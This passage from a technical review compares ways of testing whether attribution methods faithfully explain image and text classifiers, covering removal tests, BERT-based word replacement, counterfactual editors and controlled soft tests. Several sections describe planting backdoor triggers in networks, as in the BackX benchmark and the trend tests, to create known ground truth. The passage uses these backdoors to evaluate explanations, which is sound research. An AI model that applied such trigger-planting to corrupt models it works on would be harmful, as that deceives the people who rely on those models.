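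As further evidence for FUD, Zhu and colleagues show that its removal curves fall more smoothly. They measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of points on the curve in the expected order minus the share in the wrong order. A curve that falls at every step has a $\tau$ of 1. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, $\tau$ rose from 0.22 with the insertion and deletion tests to 0.69 with FUD, so about 85% of the pairs were in the expected order instead of 61%. On the vision transformer, $\tau$ rose from 0.46 to 0.78.

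High values of $\tau$ make FUD's curves easier to read, but smooth curves can still rank the attribution methods incorrectly. The classifier term lowers confidence by changing pixels in whatever region the test has removed, and a larger region gives it more pixels to change. Confidence could therefore fall steadily for any removal order, including a meaningless one.

FUD changes that order considerably. The attribution method ISA came first of eleven on the insertion test but tenth under FUD. Favouritism doesn't explain the new ranking, since ISA and three other methods in the comparison come from Zhu's own group and none of the four finished higher than sixth. Zhu and colleagues conclude that FUD clarifies which methods are more trustworthy, but the eleven methods don't include a random ranking of pixels. That check would be especially useful because, if scattered random pixels also let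 the diffusion model rebuild the image and keep confidence high, a good FUD score would be weak evidence of faithfulness.

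## Replacing words with plausible alternatives

Masking words in a removal test is less of a problem for BERT and RoBERTa, the models used in most text experiments so far, because their pretraining included the MASK token. Llama, Gemma and other generative models were trained to predict each token from the ones before it, using text without gaps, and their training may never have included a mask token. Deleting the word avoids the mask token but often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which affects everything the model computes after the gap.

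*ICE* (2026) scored attributions for language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, once by deleting tokens and once by replacing them with retrieved ones. The two scores differed by up to 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English set-ups with deletion, the attributions were "anti-faithful" compared with random baselines. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises comparing attribution methods only under identical perturbations.

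Swapping the word for another that could stand in its place keeps the sentence fluent, and the tested model needs no further training.

### Averaging over the words that could fit

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, applied this idea to an attribution method. To score word $i$, they hide it and let BERT estimate how likely each word $w$ in its vocabulary is to fill the gap. They then run the classifier with each candidate in place and average its outputs by those probabilities:

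$$\bar f_i = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. This is the average $v(S)$ defined earlier, with one word missing. The word's score is the difference between the log-odds of $f(x)$ and of $\bar f_i$, here with logarithms to base 2.

One example is the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." The classifier labels the sentence positive with 0.979 confidence. Replacing the comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look like evidence of a good review. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. "Not" lowers the confidence to 0.457, but BERT assigns that word a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affects the weighted average.

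BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so the full sum takes that many runs of the classifier for every word. Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001. That leaves 791 runs per word on average, and the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full sum. Raising the threshold to 0.001 reduces the number of runs to 33 and gives a correlation of 0.993.

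They also used BERT's replacements in a removal test. It replaces words in order of attribution with words drawn from BERT's estimates, then measures the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence, where lower is better. The test stops after replacing 20% of the words because BERT learned to fill gaps in mostly intact text and gets worse as more words go missing. On 700 film-review sentences, input marginalization scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for attributions from replacing each word with padding and 0.517 for those from using an unknown-word token.

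The quality of the language model affects the attributions. When BERT had only its general pretraining, "movie" received a score of 0.631 in one review, although the word doesn't indicate whether the reviewer liked the film. After further training on the film reviews, the score fell to 0.321. When every word in the vocabulary was equally likely, the attributions were useless.

### When the language model restores the word

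A word that fits the sentence well may be the word that was there before. Suppose a classifier is 0.95 confident that a review is positive. With any other word in place of the key one, its confidence would average 0.15, so the word is worth 0.80. But the rest of the sentence makes the key word easy to guess, and the language model gives it a probability of 0.8. The average is then

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.79,$$

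and the measured drop is 0.16 instead of 0.80. In general, if $q$ is the probability of the original word, the drop shrinks by a factor of $1-q$. A word that the language model can guess with certainty scores zero, however much the classifier depends on it. The log-odds that Kim and colleagues use soften the effect without removing it. In this example, they give the word 2.3 instead of 6.8.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that BERT's first choice was the original word for 49% of the words in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs and 65% in a reading-comprehension set with much longer texts. In those cases, its average confidence was between 0.81 and 0.86. From the lower figure, Pham and colleagues infer that a typical predictable word can't score above 0.19. This limit holds for scores based on differences in probability, but log-odds scores can exceed it, as the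 example shows.

In one example, a classifier has to recognise that "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" contradicts "A group of people prepare cars for racing". BERT restores "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, "air" with 0.988 and "balloons" with 0.963, because each word is easy to predict from the other two. All three therefore get scores near zero, even though the contradiction is between the balloons and the cars. The same error occurs in images when an inpainting model paints a removed dog's head back in.

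Leaving the original word out of the average gives the right drop of 0.80 in the invented example. But the alternatives to "hot" have a combined probability of 0.0003, and Pham and colleagues point out that such unlikely words would make the sentence implausible again, which the method was meant to avoid.

### The test that favoured its own method

Pham and colleagues reproduced the good result that Kim and colleagues had reported, but they suspected the test because the test and the attribution method both replaced words with BERT's suggestions. They added an attribution method that deletes one word at a time and closes the gap, then scored every method with two tests, one that deletes words and one that replaces them using BERT.

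| Data and test | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Deleted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews, test uses BERT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs, test uses BERT | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

*Area under the removal curve for attributions computed in four ways (lower is better), from Pham and colleagues.*

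Input marginalization came first in both tests that used BERT and last in both that deleted words. Attributions from deletion came first whenever the test deleted words, and also on the film reviews when RoBERTa supplied the replacements. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* recommends using identical perturbations for every method. This is necessary but not enough, because the shared perturbation can still match the one that a particular attribution method uses internally.

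To avoid this bias, Pham and colleagues retrained the film-review classifier after deleting the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words or replacing them using BERT. Only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant (p = 0.037). In that comparison, with 10% of the words deleted, accuracy was 74.59% for the deletion-based attributions and 76.22% for input marginalization, against 89.22% for random words. Six independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time by chance. The experiment supports their claim that input marginalization is no better than simple deletion, but it doesn't show that deletion is better.

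Another test replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random ones, which should change any attribution that describes the classifier. On the film reviews, 71% of the scores from deletion changed sign, compared with 62% of those from input marginalization, and the average change in size was about one and a half times as large for deletion. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three randomisations because the factor $1-q$ keeps them there for any classifier.

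Predictable words get low scores, which also weakens some of the original evidence for input marginalization. Kim and colleagues counted it as a success that words annotators had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced them. But punctuation and words like "to" are easy to predict, so many of them would have scored low whether or not the classifier used them.

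### One missing word or many

Unfamiliar input may not be a major problem when only one word is missing. Deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, while replacing it with BERT's suggestions lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 4.9 points. LIME deletes about half the words at a time, and accuracy on the resulting texts fell by 16 to 26 points.

Replacing the words LIME normally deletes with BERT's top predictions improved LIME's attributions. When Pham and colleagues deleted the 30% of words ranked most important and retrained, accuracy was 70.8% with attributions made using BERT's replacements and 77.5% with those from ordinary LIME (lower is better). The replacements improved attributions at all three removal levels, but by only 0.1 points at 30% when the retraining data also used BERT's replacements instead of deletions.

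Removal tests usually take out several words too, so plausible replacements should help them more than they helped single-word attributions. BERT is also less likely to restore the original words when an entire phrase is missing. Without "hot air balloons", it has only "people prepare" and "takeoff" as context. But if an attribution selects only "hot" and "air", BERT can restore them from "balloons", and the test then underrates the attribution. *ICE* warns of a similar error with retrieved tokens, which may preserve some of the signal and make attributions look less faithful than they are. With GPT-2 on Hindi text, however, filling the gaps gave a higher faithfulness score than deletion did.

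### A second model that rewrites the text

To avoid restoring the evidence, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use replacements that support a different answer. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the words that an attribution ranks highest so that the text fits a different label. The fewer words it has to rewrite before the tested model changes its prediction, the better the attribution scores.

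They train the editor on the data set the classifier was built for. In each training text they mask a random 5% to 50% of the tokens, then append the text's label, a marker and the original text. The editor learns to write out the full text after the marker, filling the gaps with words that suit the label. They train three editors, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B (the B stands for billion parameters).

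The test starts by finding the model's first and second choice of label, say "positive" and "negative". The attribution ranks tokens by how much they favour the first over the second. The test masks the top 10% and gives the masked text to the editor with the label "negative". The editor writes a complete new text, and the tested model classifies it. If the prediction hasn't changed, the test repeats this with 20% of the original masked, and so on up to 50%. An attribution's score is the average percentage masked when the prediction changes, and texts on which every attempt fails count as 50%. Only the editor receives mask tokens, so the tested model classifies ordinary sentences.

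### Checking that the rewritten text is ordinary

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measure how unfamiliar a perturbed text is by the probability the tested model assigns to it. They compute the negative log-likelihood of 200 original texts, which is high when a text is improbable, and set a threshold that 99% of them fall below. A perturbed text above the threshold counts as out-of-distribution. They run this check on Gemma-2b fine-tuned on each data set and on Google's general instruction-following version, without further fine-tuning.

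| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma | Off-the-shelf Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–99.5 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–3.4 | 97.3–100 |
| Blocked attention | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–83.8 |
| Editor, Pythia-1.4B | 0.7–1.4 | 0.7–1.7 |
| Editor, Pythia-2.8B | 0.4–1.0 | 0.8–2.6 |
| Editor, GPT-J-6B | 0.4–2.4 | 5.2–10.9 |

*Percentage of perturbed film-review sentences that count as out-of-distribution, from Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh. Each range covers six attribution methods.*

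For the off-the-shelf model, nearly every text with mask tokens is out-of-distribution. The expected rate for real sentences is 1%, and the rates for text edited by the two Pythia models are close to that. The rate for GPT-J, the largest editor, is five to eleven times the expected 1%.

Deleting words selected using the gradient's size pushed about 20% of the texts over the threshold, compared with 84% for words selected using gradient times input. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't affect all attribution methods equally, and a ranking based on deletion may partly reflect how badly each method's deletions break the sentences.

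Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the low figures for the fine-tuned model as a sign that it handles damaged text well. But the figures for mask tokens are suspiciously low, because sentences full of masks exceed the threshold less often than real sentences do. Fine-tuning trains the model to output labels, and the paper cites work showing that it weakens the general knowledge of language that such a check needs. A model that can no longer tell likely sentences from unlikely ones would produce the same low figures. Better evidence that masks do little harm to this model is that all seven replacement methods ranked the attributions similarly for it.

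For the off-the-shelf model, the three editors produced similar rankings, but the other replacement methods agreed poorly with them and with one another. This is consistent with unfamiliar inputs distorting the rankings. But the editors were all trained on the same task and data, which may explain some of their agreement.

### Fine-tuned and off-the-shelf rankings

| Attribution | Fine-tuned: masked | Fine-tuned: changed | Off-the-shelf: masked | Off-the-shelf: changed |
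|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size only | 33.5 | 67.5 | 41.4 | 34.5 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 56.5 | 40.8 | 29.5 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 22.0 | 43.6 | 28.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 18.5 | 44.7 | 23.5 |
| Random | 44.6 | 22.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 |

*Average percentage of tokens masked (lower is better) and percentage of predictions changed (higher is better) on 200 film-review sentences with the Pythia-1.4B editor, from Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh.*

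On the fine-tuned model, gradient size performed best, followed by erasure, which sets one token's embedding to zero at a time. Integrated gradients did slightly worse than random choice, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh averaged only five gradients for each text, so a more careful computation might have done better. On the off-the-shelf model, erasure narrowly beat gradient size in the share of tokens masked, and their leads over random choice shrank to about 4 points or less. No method consistently beat random choice on that model when the texts were news articles in four categories. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that attribution methods are generally less effective on models without task-specific fine-tuning. This test alone can't establish that, because the editor also changed fewer of the off-the-shelf model's predictions, and failed edits push every score towards 50.

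Because each of those failures counts as 50%, the averages in the two fine-tuned columns imply that successful edits masked about 26% of the tokens, whether the tokens were chosen by gradient or at random. The gap between 33.5 and 44.6 therefore comes entirely from how often the editor succeeded.

### What an aimed replacement adds

An editor that aims for "negative" adds negative words as well as removing positive ones. Suppose an attribution wrongly ranks "Tuesday" highest in "I saw this on Tuesday and loved it". The editor can write "I saw this on sufferance and loved it", and the prediction may change even though "Tuesday" did not influence the original prediction. Even with random masks as a baseline, the Pythia-1.4B editor changed 22.5% of the fine-tuned model's predictions on film-review sentences. With GPT-J and longer reviews, random masks changed 55.5% of the off-the-shelf model's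 predictions, against 62% for the best attribution. Some random masks hit important words, so not all of these changes come from added evidence. Filling the same gaps without a target label would help separate the two effects, but might restore the old words.

The score also depends on the editor's skill. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five ways of minimally rewriting a text to change a BERT classifier's output. Methods based on large language models produced the most natural texts but often failed to change the classifier's answer. Older methods that choose substitutes using the classifier's internals succeeded more often. Good and bad attributions would score similarly with a weak editor, which fails to change the answer wherever the gaps are, or with a very strong one, which could change it wherever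 they are.

Changing the editor can also change the ranking. On the news articles with the off-the-shelf model, KernelSHAP needed 46.1% of tokens masked with the Pythia-1.4B editor, worse than random choice (44.9%). With GPT-J it needed 37.2%, the best result of all, against 39.2% for random choice. The editor learns from the data set which wording goes with each label, so it does best when the tested model responds to the same wording. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may change the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the tested model.

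The edits also depend on one another. When masking rises to 20%, the editor rewrites the text from scratch and may fill the earlier gaps differently. If the prediction then changes, the newly masked words may have been important, or the editor may have found a better phrase for the old gaps. The editor also chooses each word based on those it has already written, so "hardly" in one gap can reverse the meaning of "good" in another. The score therefore applies to the rewritten text as a whole and can't be divided among the masked words. Allowing up to five attempts per text also makes it more likely that the prediction changes by chance.

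### Keeping the same amount of text

Tests that remove a fixed share of words remove the same number for every attribution. The "soft" tests that researchers have proposed for generative models can remove different numbers, because they use the attribution scores themselves as probabilities. The soft sufficiency test keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$, its score between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the token's embedding to zero. It then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The soft comprehensiveness test instead removes each token with probability $s_i$.

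*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that these tests favor attributions with high scores overall. An attribution that scores every word near 0.5 keeps about half the text, while one that singles out a few words keeps very little. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores had a higher soft sufficiency than integrated gradients (0.132 versus 0.089, where higher is better) because they kept more of the review, an average of 80 words versus 18.

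Their correction raises every score to the same power $\alpha$, chosen for each attribution so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Take four words with scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.16, which keep 1.58 words on average. For a target of 0.6, $\alpha$ is one half. The scores become 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the test now keeps 2.4 words. The order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and take the area under the resulting curve.

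This control clearly improved the sufficiency test on the same film reviews, where random scores fell to last place at 0.551, against 0.585 for integrated gradients. Comprehensiveness remained hard to interpret. With Mistral-7B on film-review sentences, random scores ranked first of nine methods. Huang and Chan report that attributions beat random scores only for targets above about 0.5. They leave open whether this is because the models need more context to do the task or because the attributions put the top words in the wrong order. For sufficiency, another possible explanation is that most of the embeddings are zero at low targets, which makes the input very unlike the training data.

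The results on BoolQ point to the same problem. The comprehensiveness score divides the change in output from zeroing some of the words by the change from zeroing all of them. For Llama, the areas on BoolQ ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, so zeroing some of the words changed the output more than zeroing all of them. These large values also dominate the averages. Grad-ELLM, the attribution method Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper, has the best average comprehensiveness over five data sets, at 0.919. Without BoolQ, its average is 0.550, behind plain attention weights at 0.567.

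The control prevents an attribution from gaining an unfair advantage through the amount of text it keeps. Because the test sets embeddings to zero and uses no generator, it can't restore a word or add evidence for another answer, and the score doesn't depend on an editor's skill. But it doesn't produce the plausible text that replacement was meant to provide, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the perturbed inputs may still differ from natural ones. They suggest combining their control with more meaningful replacements. In such a test, a word that the language model restored would still count as removed, so equal counts would no longer guarantee that equal amounts of text were lost.

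## How the scores themselves can be checked

Every remedy changes the scores that attributions get, but the new scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Researchers defend their remedies by showing that a detector can't easily tell the perturbed inputs from real ones, or that different versions of a test rank attribution methods similarly. Some also show that a test gives the right answer in cases where the answer is already known, which is the only one of these checks that measures accuracy directly.

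A fill that restored every removed pixel exactly would pass any out-of-distribution detector, but it would give good and worthless attributions the same score. The detector results for FUD don't rule out this problem.

Tests can agree because they share a fault. If two tests with different fills both rank methods by how compact their masks are, they will agree perfectly, even if compactness has nothing to do with faithfulness. Rong and colleagues found agreement between removal orders, which makes some errors less likely, such as a leak that lowers a method's score in one order and raises it in the other. This agreement can't reveal an error that affects both orders in the same way.

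Known answers to check a score against are rare. Zheng and colleagues made some by adding noise to an attribution, but this gives a correct ranking only among versions of the same attribution. CLEVR-XAI uses artificial scenes, so an experimenter can ask a model about an object whose position is known. But the model may also use the object's shadow, so the object's outline isn't an exact ground truth.

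### Planting a pattern that controls the prediction

A more direct way is to make a model depend on something the experimenter chose, as the backdoor benchmark mentioned earlier does. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) add a trigger pattern to some training images, relabel those images with a target class and retrain the network. The network still classifies clean images normally, but assigns up to 100% of images with the trigger to the target class.

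Suppose the trigger is a watermark and the target class is "frog". The network classifies a photograph of a lorry correctly without the watermark, but as a frog with it. The watermark must have changed the prediction, so a faithful attribution for "frog" should highlight it.

The benchmark, BackX, then replaces the marked pixels with those of the clean photograph:

$$\hat{x} = (1 - S) \odot \tilde{x} + S \odot x,$$

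where $\tilde{x}$ is the photograph with the trigger, $x$ the clean one, and $S$ is one for the top-ranked pixels and zero elsewhere. If the attribution found the watermark, this erases it and the network goes back to "lorry".

Yang and colleagues score the result in three ways. The attack success rate is the share of repaired images that the network still assigns to the target class, so lower is better. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the attribution marked. The third score checks both classes, using

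$$\Delta_{\text{true}} = \frac{f_y(\hat{x}) - f_y(\tilde{x})}{f_y(x) - f_y(\tilde{x})}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{target}} = \frac{f_t(\hat{x}) - f_t(x)}{f_t(\tilde{x}) - f_t(x)},$$

where $f_y$ and $f_t$ are the raw scores for the true and target classes. In an invented example, the watermark lowers the score for "lorry" from 8 to 3 and raises the score for "frog" from 1 to 11. After the repair, the scores are 7 and 3. The repair has restored 0.8 of what "lorry" lost, and 0.2 of what "frog" gained is still there. A perfect repair would give 1 and 0. Checking both classes guards against attributions that work like adversarial attacks, which may lower the score for "frog" without bringing back "lorry".

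BackX requires a clean copy of every test image, a network that the experimenter can retrain, and a trigger that changes the image only slightly. Yang and colleagues argue that a repaired image is never further from the clean photograph than the image with the trigger was, so it stays close to the training data. They concede that some distribution shift remains. For example, the network is trained on images with the whole watermark and images without it, so its training doesn't determine its output when the watermark is half erased.

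Trigger recall avoids this problem because it doesn't run the network on repaired images. But it is reliable only if the network relies on the whole trigger. If the network reacts to only one corner of the watermark, an attribution that marks just that corner is correct but has low recall.

Yang and colleagues also rate their own benchmark, BackX, and its rivals on four criteria: whether the test leaves the model unchanged, keeps the inputs in-distribution, provides a ground truth to compare with, and gives a score that responds to small changes in the attribution. They give BackX 3.5 points out of 4 and no other benchmark more than 3. The criteria are reasonable, but Yang and colleagues both chose them and did the scoring.

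### What the trigger revealed, and whether it applies elsewhere

The main experiments tested nine attribution methods on ResNet-18 networks, using ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign data set. Gradient-based methods, including those that sum gradients along a path, generally did better than methods such as Grad-CAM, which enlarge a coarse map to the size of the image. The path methods did best on the traffic signs and varied less between data sets, while the other gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10. All nine were better at lowering the score for the target class than at restoring the true one.

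Ignoring the signs of the scores consistently helped the plain gradient and its relatives, much as squaring the scores had under ROAR. This mattered less for the path methods, especially on data sets with darker images. Yang and colleagues used such results to choose the settings for each family of methods, then compared the families on the same three data sets, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

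A trigger is easier to find than ordinary evidence because it is enough to produce the prediction on its own and the network has no substitute for it. A heron's beak, neck and legs support one another, and the network may need two of them, or any one may be enough. An attribution method can therefore find a trigger such as a watermark reliably and still divide the credit wrongly between a beak and a neck.

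The size of the pattern also affects how well a method scores. Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse to follow a finely drawn trigger, but they scored highest in Hesse and colleagues' test on the original ResNet-50, where each image had only 16 patches to rank. Neither result shows whether Grad-CAM is faithful in general. A method's failure on a trigger is most informative about real features of a similar size and shape.

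BackX ranks attribution methods, but an experimenter could also use it to check a remedy by running the removal test on the same backdoored network and seeing whether it puts the methods in the same order as trigger recall. This would at least reveal a fill that gets the order wrong in a simple case.

A simpler planted pattern revealed a weakness that did not show up in good removal scores. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a second network, AHA, to produce attributions that do well on the deletion and insertion tests for a given classifier. After training AHA, they fine-tuned the classifier with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses. The classifier's accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%, yet AHA's map still highlighted the usual features, because the unrefined map depends only on the image and the class. The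 map shifted to the circle only after they refined it with a few steps of training on the new classifier.

### When random removal beats every attribution

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, turned to planted patterns because random choices sometimes scored better than explanations in their removal tests. In one example, a network classified a piece of code as having a security flaw with 100% confidence. Deleting the 20% of words with the largest gradients lowered that confidence by 72.33 points, and deleting the 20% chosen by integrated gradients lowered it by 72.39, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.13. They call this random dominance and found it especially on complex data.

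A random baseline can show that something is wrong, but not whether the fault lies in the fill, the removal order or the attribution. When attributions score worse than random, some researchers blame the test, since a random choice can never be a good explanation. They are right about the random choice, but the attributions might also be poor. Under ROAR, most common methods did worse than random, partly because of how the test treats negative scores.

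He and colleagues therefore stopped removing features. Their trend tests create a series of networks or inputs in which the importance of some feature changes in a known direction, then check whether the attributions change with it. The test they call evolving-model-with-backdoor starts with an ordinary network and trains a backdoor into it, saving copies along the way. For an input with the trigger, the experimenter records two figures for each copy: the probability $P_i$ of the target class, and the share $s_i$ of the trigger that the attribution's top-ranked features cover. The score is the correlation between the two series:

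$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(P, s)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_s}.$$

As the network learns the trigger, $P$ rises, and a faithful attribution should cover more of the trigger. In an example with a ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.979 for the plain gradient and 0.607 for LIME. The other two trend tests, the partial-trigger test and the evolving-model test, also use a series of changing inputs or networks.

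The correlation measures whether an attribution's coverage of the trigger rises with the probability of the target class, not how much of the trigger it covers. Suppose the probability rises from 0.02 through 0.30 and 0.70 to 0.98, while the coverage rises from 10% through 25% and 50% to 65%. The correlation is almost 1. If the coverage were a tenth as large at every step, ending at 6.5%, the correlation would be the same, although the attribution would miss nearly all of the trigger. Reporting the final coverage as well would reveal the difference.

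He and colleagues say their inputs stay in-distribution because the network keeps learning from them. This holds better for the later copies of the network than for the first, which has never seen the trigger. Still, adding a small stamp is a much milder change than the ones made in the ordinary tests they used for comparison, which removed the top-ranked features, pasted them onto a black image or added them to an image of another class.

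In those ordinary tests, none of the ten attribution methods appeared able to handle complex data. In the trend tests, some could, including integrated gradients and a version that averages its squared attributions over noisy copies of the input. The contrast is a strong reason to distrust removal tests with crude fills, but it is less informative about ROAD or generated fills.

### Four fills and the same breast scans

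The September 2026 breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much the choice of fill still matters for one fixed model. Its full results include methods that fall between the best attribution and random choice.

| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
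| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR, first version | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| GMAR, second version | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

*Area under the deletion curve (lower is better), from Poolpol and colleagues.*

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the fill. Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first with black patches, Grad-CAM ranks first with white patches and with the lowest intensity, and the two tie under attention masking. But Gradient Attention Rollout leads by only 0.001 with black patches, and the two methods' 95% intervals overlap under every fill. Under all four fills, these two methods take the first two places and HiResCAM comes last among the attributions.

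The choice of masking method changes the conclusion about HiResCAM more than it changes its rank. With attention masking, HiResCAM beats random choice by 0.095, and the intervals don't overlap. With black patches, it does slightly worse than random. A hospital that tested HiResCAM with black patches would have no reason to use it, even though testing with attention masking would have led it to conclude that HiResCAM finds real evidence.

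The GMAR scores under attention masking are uncertain, because a second table in the same paper gives 0.445 and 0.447 for what should be the same measurement. With those values, GMAR would rank below HiResCAM, and the fill would affect the ranking more.

Other choices also changed the results. When only the first 30% of removals counted, Gradient Attention Rollout did better than Grad-CAM (0.110 against 0.117). Averaging the maps over all three diagnoses, so that they no longer explained a particular one, worsened Grad-CAM's score with attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random choice. That comparison also replaced signed gradients with absolute ones, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole difference.

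### Why the scores can't compare models

Some researchers compare two models by applying the same attribution method to both, running a removal test on each, and treating the higher score as a sign of the more interpretable model. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show why this fails. They replace words with an unknown-word token, in the order given by integrated gradients, until the model changes its answer. Fidelity is one minus the average share of words replaced, and a text scores zero if the model's answer never changes.

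| Data | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Never changed, BERT | Never changed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 86.0 |
| Other online comments | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5 | 14.0 |

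*Results in per cent, from Crothers and colleagues. F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms.*

On the Wikipedia comments, which the models classify as toxic or harmless, BERT and RoBERTa are about equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice as high. The last two columns explain the gap. RoBERTa never changed its answer on 86% of the comments, however many words were missing, and each of those comments scores zero. Without the zeros, average fidelity is about 84 for RoBERTa and 33 for BERT, which reverses the order, though the two averages then cover different comments.

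About 9% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic, and BERT's prediction never changed on about the same share of comments. The figures would fit if BERT classifies heavily masked comments as toxic and RoBERTa classifies them as harmless. If so, fidelity mostly reflects what each model outputs when almost all of its input is masked, much as the output for a single MASK token determined the scores in Hase and colleagues' one-word example. Keeping the prediction "harmless" is also sensible, since deleting words from a polite comment doesn't make it an insult.

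Replacing the words that a good attribution ranks highest can still leave the model's answer unchanged. One model was 99.1% confident that "The beautiful images and solemn words" came from a positive review. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", which integrated gradients had ranked highest, lowered its confidence to 71.7%, but replacing two more words raised it to 94.8%. The three words did have the most effect, but the text counts as a complete failure because the model's answer stayed positive.

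Crothers and colleagues still consider such scores meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. The MRI results suggest also requiring that the fill clearly separate at least some attributions from random choice. The warning about comparing models also applies to remedies that alter the model, since a network trained with masks may simply respond differently to missing input.

### What papers reported in 2026

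Several papers from 2026 address the choice of fill by using more than one. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) decided in advance that their main test would replace pixels with the average colour, and they repeated the test with blur. They compared their attribution method with an older one, MambaLRP, on a small and a large version of the image classifier VMamba. The score was the area under the LeRF curve minus the area under the MoRF curve, measured on 1,000 images they had not used to choose settings.

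With the average colour as the fill, MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP on both classifiers, scoring 4.16 against 3.88 on the small one and 3.81 against 3.72 on the large one. Random rankings scored about 0.01. With blur, the results no longer met Kakati and Puhan's standard for superiority. They showed only that MambaLIFT was not worse by more than 0.10 on the small classifier and was equivalent to MambaLRP on the large one. Kakati and Puhan had tuned both methods using the average colour, so blur tested them on a fill that neither had been tuned for. They say that MambaLIFT's advantage depends on the fill.

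*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) also used the average colour for its main test and added ROAD as a supplementary test. Its method, SEAMS, searches for a small region that is enough to preserve the model's output. SEAMS came first in both tests on a vision transformer, but other methods changed rank. LeGrad fell from fourth to eighth of ten, while integrated gradients rose from eighth to fourth.

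The fill alone can't explain these changes. The main test averaged over removals of 0% to 90% of the pixels, while the ROAD figures came from images that kept only the top 10%. Keeping a small, sufficient region is also what SEAMS optimises for, and ROAD is weakest when so many pixels are missing.

Schinagl and colleagues averaged all their main results over black, average-colour and blurred fills. They also ran the test used by an earlier method, MDA, with black for deletion and an adjusted blur for insertion. They added ROAD as a supplement.

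| Method | Average of three fills | MDA's own test | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, unrefined | 0.473 | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| ViT-CX | 0.396 | 0.486 | 0.463 |

*Insertion area minus deletion area, or for ROAD the LeRF result minus the MoRF result (higher is better), from Schinagl and colleagues. The first column covers 50,000 images, the others a selection of 5,000.*

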